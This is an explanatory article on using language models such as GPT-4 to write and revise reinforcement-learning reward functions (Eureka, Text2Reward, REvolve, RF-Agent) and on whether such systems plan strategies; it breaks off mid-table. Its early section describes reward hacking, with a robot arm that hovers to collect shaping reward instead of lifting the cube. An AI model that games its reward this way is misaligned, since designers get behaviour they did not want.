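# LLM-written reward functions for reinforcement learning, and whether the systems that write them plan strategies

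## Rewards, reward design and what counts as planning a strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error. At every step the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training gradually changes the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the function that produces these rewards. Since 2023 researchers have given much of this job to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Some systems write the reward function as computer code and revise it after each round of training. Others have a model score images or video of the agent instead of writing code.

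Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, sort the uses of language models in reinforcement learning into four roles, including "reward designer" and "decision-maker". These two are easy to confuse because a model that writes a good reward for a robot seems to have understood how the robot should do the task, and people readily call that planning. Whether they are right depends on what "planning" means and on what the system computes.

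### Agent, policy and return

The simulation package robosuite includes a task in which a robot arm has to lift a cube off a table. By default the arm receives 20 commands a second for 1,000 steps, so one attempt, or episode, lasts 50 seconds. The agent is the program that issues the commands. The environment is the simulated world the commands act on, including the arm's joints, the table, the cube and gravity. At each step the environment is in some state *s* (the joint angles, the position of the cube), the agent picks an action *a* (a small movement, opening or closing the fingers), and the environment moves to a new state.

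The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its action. It is usually a neural network, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that it picks action *a* in state *s*. A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment, recorded as numbers or video.

The reward function gives the agent a number *r* at each step. What the agent tries to raise is the return, the sum of these numbers over the whole episode, with later ones counting for less:

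$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now (five seconds for this arm) counts for about 0.37.

Training starts from a policy that moves the arm more or less at random. The learning algorithm collects rollouts, identifies which actions led to a higher return than usual, and adjusts the network to make those actions more probable. It repeats this, often for millions of steps. The goal of lifting a cube enters training only through the reward function, to the extent that its author managed to express it.

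### Sparse and dense rewards

The most faithful reward for the cube is also the simplest. robosuite's default reward is 2.25 when the cube is off the table and 0 otherwise. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it is zero almost everywhere. At the start of training, the arm moves at random and gets no reward until it happens to bring its open fingers around the cube, close them and rise, in that order. Until then, every rollout has the same return, which gives the algorithm no basis for favoring one rollout over another.

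The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards so that the agent learns faster. The result is a dense reward. In the shaped version of the cube task, robosuite pays up to 1 for reaching the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), a paper that uses the same lifting task, writes the reaching part as

$$1 - \tanh(10\,d)$$

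where *d* is the distance between the centre of the gripper and the centre of the cube. With *d* in metres, this pays about 0.005 at 30 centimetres, 0.24 at 10 centimetres and 0.80 at 2 centimetres. A movement toward the cube now raises the reward a little, long before the first successful lift. (The border between sparse and dense is blurry. That paper's "sparse" reward for lifting already pays 1 for touching the cube.)

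Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Support2Sim*, compared sparse and dense rewards on four simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana on top of a cracker box. For each task they trained one policy on each kind of reward and kept everything else the same, including the number of training steps (about three million). The sparse reward gave 1 for success at the final step. The dense reward rose as the hand approached, grasped, lifted, transported and released the object. From ordinary starting positions, the sparse policies never reached the object, although 40% of their training episodes began with the hand already in place above the object or holding it. The dense policies reached the object in all four tasks, and the banana policy lifted the banana in 119 of 128 trials. But no policy of either kind completed a task, and in three of the four tasks the dense policy stopped before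 grasping.

Intermediate rewards also have a drawback, because the agent can pursue any of them for its own sake. Suppose an engineer decides that the cube episode should end as soon as the cube leaves the table. An arm that waits with open fingers around the cube earns almost 1 per step from the reaching term. At γ = 0.99, with most of the episode still to run, its return is about 100. An arm that lifts the cube earns 2.25 only once, so training will tend to produce an arm that hovers. In robosuite itself, every episode runs its full length, so an arm that keeps the cube raised earns 2.25 per step, for a return of roughly 225, and lifting earns more than hovering. The rewards are the same in both versions, so someone checking only the reward code would not see the problem. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not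 want.

Experts often make such mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to design a reward and use it to train an agent in a very simple grid world. For 53% of them, the best policy under their reward was not the behaviour they intended. The experts tended to treat the reward as a mark for how good each situation is, but the algorithm adds the marks up. The hovering arm is an example of this error. A mark of 1 for being next to the cube seems fair, but the total can include several hundred of them. One kind of shaping, called potential-based, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but ad hoc rewards have no such guarantee.

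### The reward design problem

If the numbers in a reward function are a poor guide to its quality, the designer needs another way to judge it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed one by separating the reward, which the agent learns to maximize, from the fitness, by which the designer judges what the agent has done. Earlier work had mostly not distinguished the two. Under this definition, a good reward is one that produces agents with high fitness, whether or not it resembles the fitness.

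In the best-known experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The obvious choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very badly. The best reward function gave −0.05 to an agent that was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, in effect a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent seldom ate.

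In another of their experiments, closed boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes throughout. This did not increase its fitness for the first 10,000 steps, but by the time the food appeared, the agent had already learned to open the boxes.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of reward-writing methods by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, states the resulting problem in one line:

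$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

It reads most easily from the inside out.

- *R* is a candidate reward, one reward function proposed during a search. 𝓡 is the set of all the candidates open to the designer, for instance every Python function of the positions of arm and cube.
- *M* is the environment without a reward: the arm, the table, the physics.
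- 𝒜 with the subscript *M* is the learning procedure. It takes a reward, trains a policy in *M* on that reward, and returns the policy.
- *F* is the benchmark score, another name for fitness. It assigns a number to the finished policy. If the task is to hold the cube up for two seconds and the policy manages eight holds in ten attempts, *F* is 0.8.
- 𝔼 is the average over chance, since two training runs on the same reward can turn out differently.
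- The arg max is the set of rewards for which that average is highest, and *R*\* is any member of the set. Several quite different rewards may be equally good.

The agent receives only *R*, but the designer cares about *F*. If one arm earns a return of 225 under one reward and another earns 9,000 under a different reward, the designer can't use those numbers to judge which arm lifts the cube more reliably, because they are in different units. *F* is itself a stand-in for what the designer wants, so a policy can score well on *F* and still behave badly. The formula is also narrower than it was in 2009, when Singh and colleagues measured fitness over the agent's whole life, including learning, and averaged it over many environments. The newer version measures only the finished policy in a single environment.

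The formula includes the learning procedure, so how good a reward is depends on how the agent learns. Booth and colleagues tested this in their own version of the food-and-water grid. They ranked thousands of reward functions by the task performance each produced, then changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm and ranked them again. The rankings were largely uncorrelated. In their study, 68% of the experts had fitted their reward to one particular choice of algorithm or settings.

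No one can compute *F* by reading the reward code, either. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) makes this part of the definition. The designer can only query *F*, which means giving it a policy and getting back a score, so each query requires a training run. The example budget in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is five rounds of ten candidates, with a million steps each. At 20 steps a second, those 50 million steps would take a real robot arm about 29 days, which is one reason this work is done in simulators that run many copies of the task at high speed.

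In practice, designers propose a reward, train a policy on it, evaluate the behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. This is called iterative reward design or, informally, "graduate student descent". In the survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had found their latest reward by trial and error. When a language model proposes and revises the rewards, it usually works from a description of the task and the environment's source code. Researchers hide the hand-written reference reward that comes with the test environment so that the model cannot copy it.

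### Three things that go by the name of planning

The formula describes a search over reward programs. One candidate for the cube task might weight reaching and lifting equally, the next might multiply the lifting term by five, and a third might add a penalty for jerky movement. The example in Ma and colleagues shows these kinds of edit: a changed constant, a changed formula and a new term. The search can be long and clever, but it compares reward functions. Two different rewards may lead to the same grasp, and several quite different movements that nobody listed may satisfy the same reward, such as "the cube is up".

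Splitting a task into subgoals is closer to the everyday meaning of "planning". A subgoal is an intermediate state to reach on the way to the goal. In a cube-lifting task, for example, the subgoals might be to get the fingers around the cube, grip it, raise it and hold it still. A reward function can then reward each subgoal in turn. The sequence is a single plan, and a system can produce a sensible one without checking whether another would work better.

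Choosing among strategies requires at least two routes to the goal. Suppose the cube is close to a wall. The arm could grip it from above, slide it to the edge of the table and grip it from the side, or tip it against the wall and scoop it up. Each route has its own subgoals and can fail in different ways. A system that plans in this sense considers the routes before training and has a reason for the one it picks.

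One system may do all of these, or any one without the others. It can search over rewards that all encode the same subgoals, and if it chooses a strategy, it still needs subgoals and a reward.

### What makes a set of actions a strategy

A strategy is a course of behaviour whose steps work together toward a goal, stated at a higher level than single actions. In *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025) make "work together" measurable. In their example, an agent has to cross a maze, and a key slightly off the long route opens a door to a shortcut. Fetching the key takes time, but the shortcut saves more. If the door is blocked, an agent that planned well will no longer fetch the key, which shows that it was fetching the key in order to use the door.

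Fetching the key is the set-up decision and going through the door is the pay-off decision. The strategic link score between them is the drop in the probability of the set-up when the pay-off becomes unavailable:

$$\text{score} = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi^{\text{blocked}}(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the policy the planner normally produces, π-blocked is the policy it produces when it plans with the pay-off ruled out, and (*s*, *a*) is the set-up decision. A score of 1 means the agent makes the set-up only for the pay-off, and a score of 0 means the set-up is worth making even without the pay-off.

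A two-step example shows why the score is meaningful only if the planner replans. An agent chooses twice between a cautious action, which always pays 1, and a bold one. In the first version, the bold action pays 0.5 the first time it is taken and 2.5 the second. Choosing it twice gives the best total, 3. If the second bold action is forbidden, the first becomes a mistake, since 0.5 + 1 is less than the 2 from being cautious twice, and the score is 1. In the second version, the bold action pays 1.5 each time. Choosing it twice again gives the best total, 3, but the first bold action remains worthwhile when the second is forbidden, so the score is 0. Both agents choose the bold action twice, so watching them can't reveal that only the first has a strategy in this sense.

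The test does not require access to the planner's internal workings. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also ran it on a traffic simulator, where drivers could leave a main road for a highway at any of ten junctions. When the researchers closed the main road after the last junction, the best response was to leave at the first, but the simulated drivers mostly changed course at the ninth, where the share staying on the main road fell by 25 percentage points. Collectively, these drivers plan about one junction ahead.

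For the cube, the score depends on whether the reward is shaped. Under the sparse reward, closing the fingers earns nothing unless a lift follows. If the cube were glued to the table and movement carried a small penalty, a well-trained arm should stop closing its fingers, so grasp and lift are strongly linked. Under robosuite's dense reward, the grasp earns 0.25 per step whether or not the cube can move, so the arm would still close its fingers and the score falls to 0. Shaping thus breaks a strategy into separately rewarded steps, which makes learning easier but is also why an agent may stop at an intermediate step.

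The score's inventors point out two limits. The score is based on pairs of decisions, so if an agent fetches a key that opens either of two doors, blocking one door may change nothing. When actions are continuous, as with a real robot arm, someone has to decide how large a range of actions to block.

A learning algorithm can discover strongly linked actions by itself, even under a crude reward. Finding a strategy in the trained policy therefore does not show that the language model that wrote the reward considered one, let alone several.

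### Four questions about a system

To find out whether a system chooses among strategies, one has to look at what it does before the agent is trained. Four questions cover it:

1. Does the system state more than one course of behaviour?
2. Does it estimate whether the agent can carry each out?
3. Does it estimate what each would earn?
4. Does it choose on those estimates?

The second question concerns feasibility, the probability that the agent can learn and carry out a strategy within its training budget. The definition includes the budget because a robot may be physically capable of a task that it is unlikely to learn in the training available. In the experiments of Chopra and colleagues, policies that imitated 3,000 scripted demonstrations per task succeeded in 91% of trials on average, though they controlled the arm somewhat differently. The robot was therefore physically capable of the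 four tasks, but their feasibility was close to zero for an agent learning from reward alone in three million steps.

The third question is about expected value, the average return from trying a strategy, including failed attempts. Scooping the cube off the wall might be the quickest strategy when it works but still be the worst choice if the cube usually ends up on the floor.

The answer to the second and third questions is still no for a system that trains a policy on every candidate reward and keeps the one with the best score. Its measurements are often very good, but it gets them only after using up its training budget, and they evaluate reward functions rather than courses of behaviour. Listing strategies is not enough either. A model may write down three ways to lift a cube and always pursue the first, or give each a probability and choose on other grounds. The test used for the key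 and the door applies here too: changing the estimate shows whether the choice depends on it. If cutting a strategy's estimated feasibility from 0.9 to 0.1 never affects which strategy the agent trains on, the estimate plays no part in the decision.

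## Eureka: writing reward code and improving it from training results

In 2023, three groups of researchers used GPT-4 to write reward functions for robots. Their systems differ mainly in how much of the reward people had to write beforehand and what information the model receives after its first attempt.

### Language to Rewards and Text2Reward

Language models know a good deal about how bodies move but are bad at producing motor commands, because very little of their training text is about the torque on a particular joint. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, therefore put a reward function between the language and the motors. Their system calls GPT-4 twice. The first prompt contains a template of sentences about the robot's movement, with blanks for choices and numbers, and the model fills it in to suit the user's request. The second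 has the model turn this description into code, which sets the weights and targets of reward terms that the researchers wrote in advance:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each *r*ᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ. For the height *h* of the robot's body, *r*ᵢ is *h* − ψᵢ. The function *n*ᵢ turns this difference into a penalty that is never negative, and *w*ᵢ is the penalty's weight. If the penalty is the absolute difference and the model chooses a target of 0.5 metres and a weight of 2, a robot whose body is at 0.3 metres gets −0.4 from this term.

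The system uses a planning program called MuJoCo MPC instead of training a policy. The program works out a good sequence of actions in a simulator and replans at every control step, so a user can watch the result immediately and type a correction. Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, nine for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. It reliably solved 90% of them, compared with 50% for a rival method in which GPT-4 called ready-made movement skills.

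The drawback is that the model can only use reward terms that somebody has already written. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead had GPT-4 write the whole dense reward function from a short description of the environment, given as Python classes that list the robot, the objects and their properties. Sending the error message back to the model when the code crashed cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

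Xie and colleagues tested the model's rewards on 17 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer and pushing a chair. On 13 of them, policies trained on the model's rewards matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards, or came close, in both final success and speed of learning. The expert rewards had an advantage because the researchers had tuned the learning algorithm to suit them. They also tried six locomotion behaviours for which no expert reward existed. A one-legged hopper moved forward in 100% of its rollouts, did a front flip in 99% and did a back flip in 100%. A four-legged "ant" moved forward in 94%, lay down in 98% and waved a leg in 95%. The researchers judged success themselves from 100 videos of each behaviour.

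Some of the rewards contained subgoals. When the prompt included an expert's reward for a similar task, GPT-4's code for lifting a cube used conditions to separate approaching, grasping and lifting. Without that example, the code mostly added the reward terms together, and policies trained with it usually performed worse.

Text2Reward can also revise a reward, but it needs a user to watch videos of the trained policy and comment in plain language. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate of one set of policies from zero to almost 100%, though rewards that started out worse improved less.

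### One round of Eureka

Eureka, the system by Ma and colleagues, has neither a menu of terms nor a person in the loop. Its feedback comes from training.

The model first receives a one-sentence task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the part of the environment's source code that computes the agent's observations. A script extracts this code so the model knows which quantities it can use. The rest of the prompt is general advice on writing rewards, including a requirement that the function return each of its terms separately as well as their total.

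GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate rewards independently from the same prompt. Some of them don't run, but sampling many makes it unlikely that all of them fail. If half of all candidates crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be about 1 in 65,000. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one candidate ran in the first round.

The candidates that do run can differ widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, with eight candidates instead of 16. All eight ran, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst produced one that never succeeded.

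Eureka tests each candidate reward function by training a policy on it. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, in a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can speed up training by up to a thousandfold. Each candidate gets only one training run, so a mediocre reward function can score highest in a round by luck.

The candidate whose policy has the highest benchmark score goes into the next prompt with a report on its training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new rewards based on it. The prompt leaves out the other 15 candidates and everything from earlier rounds, so each new batch is based on the latest winner even if an earlier one scored higher. Eureka separately saves the best reward from the whole search and returns it at the end. A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, training up to 400 policies for each task. Each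 search took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

### The reward reflection

Ma and colleagues call the report on training the reward reflection. A benchmark score alone shows that a reward failed but not which part was at fault. The reflection therefore lists the value of each reward term at about ten points during training, along with its maximum, mean and minimum. It gives the same figures for the benchmark score and episode length.

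The prompt gives the model rules for interpreting the training results. If the success rate stays near zero, the model "must rewrite the entire reward function". If a reward term hardly changes during training, "RL is not able to optimize this component as it is written", and the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. If a term is much larger than the rest, the model needs to rescale it.

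Here is how this might go for an arm that has to hold a cube 20 centimetres above a table. The code and the numbers are invented.

```python
def compute_reward(gripper, cube, height, target=0.20):
    reach = exp(-10 * distance(gripper, cube))
    lift  = min(height / target, 1.0)
    hold  = 1.0 if abs(height - target) < 0.005 else 0.0
    return reach + lift + hold, {"reach": reach, "lift": lift, "hold": hold}
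```

Suppose the reflection contains these averages per step:

| | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| lift | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| hold | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| success rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The arm has learned to reach the cube and raise it, but the hold term has hardly moved. It pays only within half a centimetre of the target, and the lift term pays in full at any height above 20 centimetres. An arm that stops at 30 centimetres therefore earns 1.95 per step and would earn the same at 25, so nothing draws it back down. The success rate calls for a complete rewrite, strictly speaking, but two of the three terms are clearly working. A sensible revision changes one line:

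```python
    hold  = 3.0 * exp(-20 * abs(height - target))
```

Now the arm earns about 2.36 at 30 centimetres, 3.05 at 25 and 4.95 at 20, so every centimetre in the right direction pays.

The model never sees the arm, so it has to infer the behaviour from the table. These numbers could also come from an arm that waves the cube around above the mark, which might need a different fix.

Ma and colleagues give a real example of this. In the second round of a search on the running humanoid, the reward included exponential terms for speed and upright posture. During training, the speed term rose from 1 to 204, while the posture term stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that posture was having little effect. It divided both exponents by larger constants and added a penalty for energy use. At the same speed and height, the new terms would be roughly 2.9 for speed and 1.1 for posture, so posture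 now had some weight. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

### What the experiments found

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks came with the simulator, and they range from balancing a pole on a cart to turning an object in a robot hand. The other 20 involve a pair of five-fingered Shadow Hands that pour from a kettle, open scissors or throw an object from one hand to the other. They mainly compared Eureka's rewards with the shaped rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

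Each final reward's score is the average of the best scores from five newly trained policies. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on all nine tasks in the first group and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. Together these make up 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, which the paper's abstract gives as the share on which Eureka "outperforms human experts".

The abstract also reports an average improvement of 52%. The scale behind it is

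$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

where each word stands for the benchmark score of policies trained on that reward, and the sparse reward is the benchmark score itself used as a reward. A value of 1 means Eureka is level with the human-written reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Otherwise a few tasks would have swamped the rest: one of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet reached 11.98.

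The benchmark's makers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka could train up to 400 policies per task and pick winners by the same score used in the comparison, while the human-written rewards got no similar search. The results show that GPT-4 with a large search beats one expert-written reward on most of these tasks, but not that GPT-4 understands reward design better than experts do.

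An experiment with human-written starting points supports the weaker reading. Ma and colleagues had Eureka revise the expert-written reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. On every task they selected, the result beat both the original human reward and ordinary Eureka. On the kettle task, one round of revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. They attribute this to people knowing which quantities matter, such as the distance from spout to bucket, but being less good at combining them.

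Eureka's rewards were often unlike the human ones. Compared step by step, the two were mostly only weakly correlated, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. For the cabinet reward that reached 11.98, it was negative (−0.30). That reward includes a term few engineers would write, *e*²⁰ˣ for a drawer opened by *x* metres. The term is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,400 at 0.39 metres, where the task counts as done.

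Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

- **Revision.** They replaced the first two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32. This did worse on both groups of tasks.
- **Reflection.** They gave the model only the benchmark score after each round. The average normalized score on the nine simulator tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest losses on the most complicated robots.
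- **Language model.** They replaced GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. Performance dropped but still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most of the nine tasks.

Later evidence partly supports revising reward code over several rounds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* repeated the test in 2026 on ten manipulation tasks, dividing 16 candidates into rounds in different ways. The division made no difference on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three, which were among the harder ones. The evidence for the reflection looks weaker, since feedback on individual reward terms was not among the four design choices that clearly helped in that study.

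Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to teach a simulated Shadow Hand to spin a pen through a fixed pattern as many times as it can. They trained it in two stages. First, they had Eureka write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy on it. They then continued training that policy on the same reward, with the orientations that make up a spin as successive targets. The hand learned to spin the pen many times in a row. The policy from the first stage alone couldn't complete one spin, and neither could a policy trained on spinning from scratch.

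A final experiment dealt with goals that the benchmark score leaves out. The humanoid is scored on forward speed, but a fast run can look alarming. Ma and colleagues had a person comment on the running in everyday language, and Eureka wrote one new reward per round from the comments, without automatic reflection. Then 20 students compared videos of the resulting policy with videos of the best ordinary Eureka policy. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, although it was a little slower.

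All these results date from 2023 and used a model that is now more than three years old, so they are poor evidence of what a current model can do in the same loop.

### From simulation to real robots

Movements that work in a simulator can fail on a real machine, and a search that selects only for score does nothing to exclude them. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that Eureka's reward for a four-legged robot produced a policy that ran at 1.83 metres per second in simulation, dragging a hip and three feet along the ground. On the real robot, the policy fell face-first at the starting line. The researchers then added a safety instruction to the task description, saying that the robot should be steady, keep its torso about 34 centimetres up, and move its legs smoothly and within their limits. With a reward written to this instruction, the robot ran at 1.70 metres per second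 in simulation and 1.21 in reality. DrEureka also adds variation in the physics during training, so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. It tests how much change in friction, mass and other properties the policy can tolerate, and GPT-4 uses the results to choose the ranges for retraining. The 16 policies trained this way averaged 1.66 metres per second on the real robot, and the best reached 1.83. A reward and ranges designed by people gave 1.32. The same method taught the robot to balance on a yoga ball, for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory and for more than four minutes in some outdoor runs.

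### What Eureka compares

Eureka does not prompt GPT-4 to list different ways of doing a task. Two of the 16 candidate reward functions may well lead to different grasps, but that would be accidental, and the system would not record it.

The model does sometimes reason about behaviour in the text around its code. In a search on turning an object in a robot hand, it proposed a penalty for high rotation speeds, to "reinforce stable spinning behavior". One could call this a small piece of planning. But the search selects on scores, so the reasoning doesn't have to be right, and here the code did something else. Above a speed of 5, it subtracts

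$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$$

where ω is the speed. This is about 0.90 at a speed of 5.01 and less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6. An object turning slightly too fast costs the agent a lot, and one turning much too fast costs almost nothing, which is close to the opposite of what the model described. The new policy still scored 10.43, up from 9.29. (With one training run for each reward, the gain may be luck.)

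Eureka tests its candidate rewards, which is the best argument for calling it a planner. If a reward depends on a movement the robot can't learn, the resulting policy will score badly and Eureka will drop the reward. But the score is available only after training, and it rates a reward program rather than a course of behaviour. If a reward for scooping the cube off a wall scores lower than one for gripping it from above because of a badly chosen constant, Eureka discards the strategy along with the constant. The next prompt contains only the best-scoring reward, so it doesn't show the model that scooping was an option.

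In these papers, people made the clearest choices between courses of behaviour. Ma and colleagues, not GPT-4, decided that the hand should learn to turn the pen before learning to spin it. The safety instruction in *DrEureka* specifies how the robot should carry itself. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot told to open a cabinet, which could pull either the handle or the edge of the door. In their system, the robot first learns one of the two, and the user then chooses between them by commenting on a video.

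Most of these reward functions are weighted sums, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. If the first batch misses a way of doing the task, later rounds therefore probably won't add it. Some later methods try to explore more options with search trees or populations of rewards, and others screen candidates before training on them.

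## REvolve and RF-Agent: searching among many candidate rewards

Eureka shows the model only the winner of each round, so the search loses any useful terms in the other 15 rewards. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that this greedy search wastes training runs and can settle too early on a mediocre design. They also object to Eureka's reliance on a benchmark score, arguing that anyone who could write a good score for driving a car could just as easily write a good reward. This argument is convincing for driving, since much of what passengers want is hard to put into a formula, but less convincing for lifting a cube, where "the cube is up" is a good score but too sparse to be a good reward.

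### Islands of rewards

REvolve keeps a population of rewards and makes new ones from it. GPT-4 first writes 16 rewards, and the system trains a policy on each and randomly assigns the rewards to 13 groups called islands. To make a new reward, the system picks an island, favouring those with high average fitness, and then picks parents from it, favouring the fitter ones. Half the time, GPT-4 mutates one parent by changing a single term. Otherwise, it uses crossover, which combines the best terms of two parents. For example, if one reward for the cube task has a good term for reaching and another has a good term for holding still, crossover can combine them. Occasionally, a reward migrates to another island.

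A new reward joins its island only if its fitness at least equals the island's average. If the average is 1510 and the best member has 1600, a new reward with 1512 gets in. Hazra and colleagues chose the average over the maximum to keep the population varied. The islands serve the same purpose, since a reward that succeeds early can't immediately spread to all of them. But with 16 rewards on 13 islands, most islands start with two members or fewer, so crossover has few rewards to combine.

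People judge the fitness of the candidate rewards. In each generation, ten volunteers each watch 20 pairs of 30-to-40-second videos and choose the better video in each pair or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and this feedback is given to GPT-4 as text when it revises the reward.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

REvolve turns these choices into fitness scores with the Elo system, best known for rating chess players. Every reward starts at 1500. When viewers compare a policy trained on reward A with one trained on reward B, the system works out A's expected result, *E*, and then adjusts A's rating, *σ*:

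$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}} \qquad\qquad \sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A)$$

The actual result *f* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If A is rated 1500 and B is rated 1600, *E* for A is 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, and B loses the same number. If A loses, it drops 11.5 points, which is less than it would gain by winning because a loss was more likely.

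The formula for *E* is also the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *s* and sets A's chance of beating B at *s*ᴬ/(*s*ᴬ + *s*ᴮ). Setting *s* = 10^(σ/400) gives the Elo formula. Elo adjusts the ratings after every comparison, so the order of the comparisons matters, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once to find the ratings that make them most probable. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses Bradley–Terry ratings to rank whole methods, counting the higher benchmark score as a win.

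Hazra and colleagues ran REvolve for seven generations on three simulated tasks: driving a car through a neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a five-fingered hand. They gave Eureka the same kind of human feedback, and also ran both systems with automatic feedback, using a hand-written score and statistics on the reward terms. New volunteers then compared the best policies, with these Elo ratings:

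| | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The population and the human feedback both help, but the gaps are smaller than they may look. By the formula, viewers would prefer REvolve's policy to that of Eureka with human feedback about 61% of the time for driving, 60% for the hand and 54% for the humanoid. Hazra and colleagues also ran each search only twice, because one generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

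REvolve's driving reward also worked in a new landscape. Policies trained there from scratch with it lasted 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average, compared with 759 for Eureka's reward and 710 for the expert's. In heavier traffic all three did badly, and REvolve's policy averaged only 135 of 1,000 steps.

### RF-Agent's tree of rewards

REvolve's prompts show GPT-4 the parents of a new reward but not the series of revisions that led to them. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps that history in a tree. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that mostly explores promising moves but also tries some neglected ones. Each node, which in a game would be a position, is a reward function together with the results of training a policy on it. A node's children are revisions of its reward function.

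The system starts at the top of the tree and moves each time to the child with the highest UCT (upper confidence bound for trees) value, until it reaches a node without children. The language model then writes eight new rewards. Two change the structure of the node's existing reward, two change only its constants, and two borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree. Another draws on the chain of revisions that led to the node, and the last must take a different form from rewards sampled on other branches. The system trains a policy on each new reward and passes the results back up the tree.

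Before writing any code, the model states its idea in a sentence, which Gao and colleagues call the "design thought". Later prompts include this thought, so once the code runs, the model rewrites it to match what the code does. Without either step, the score fell by 20% on a running task and by 35% on a robot-hand task.

The UCT value of a child *c* with parent *p* is

$$\frac{Q(c) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N(p)+1)}{N(c)}} + \text{softmax}(v(c))\right)$$

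*Q* is a node's value. It starts at the node's own benchmark score, and each update moves it 70% of the way to the value of its best child. A reward that scored 0.10 but led to a revision worth 0.60 thus rises to 0.45, so the search can still return to weak rewards with good descendants. *N* counts visits, so the square root is large for nodes the search has rarely visited. The last term is the model's own rating of the reward. The prompt tells the model to "imagine how an expert-level strategy completes the task", describe the movements, and rate from −1 to 1 how well the reward matches them. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and shrinks to zero over the search.

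This invented example shows a choice between two nodes that are their parent's only children. Values in the tree range from 0 to 0.50, and λ has fallen to 0.3.

| | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Value *Q* | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Rescaled value | 0.80 | 0.70 |
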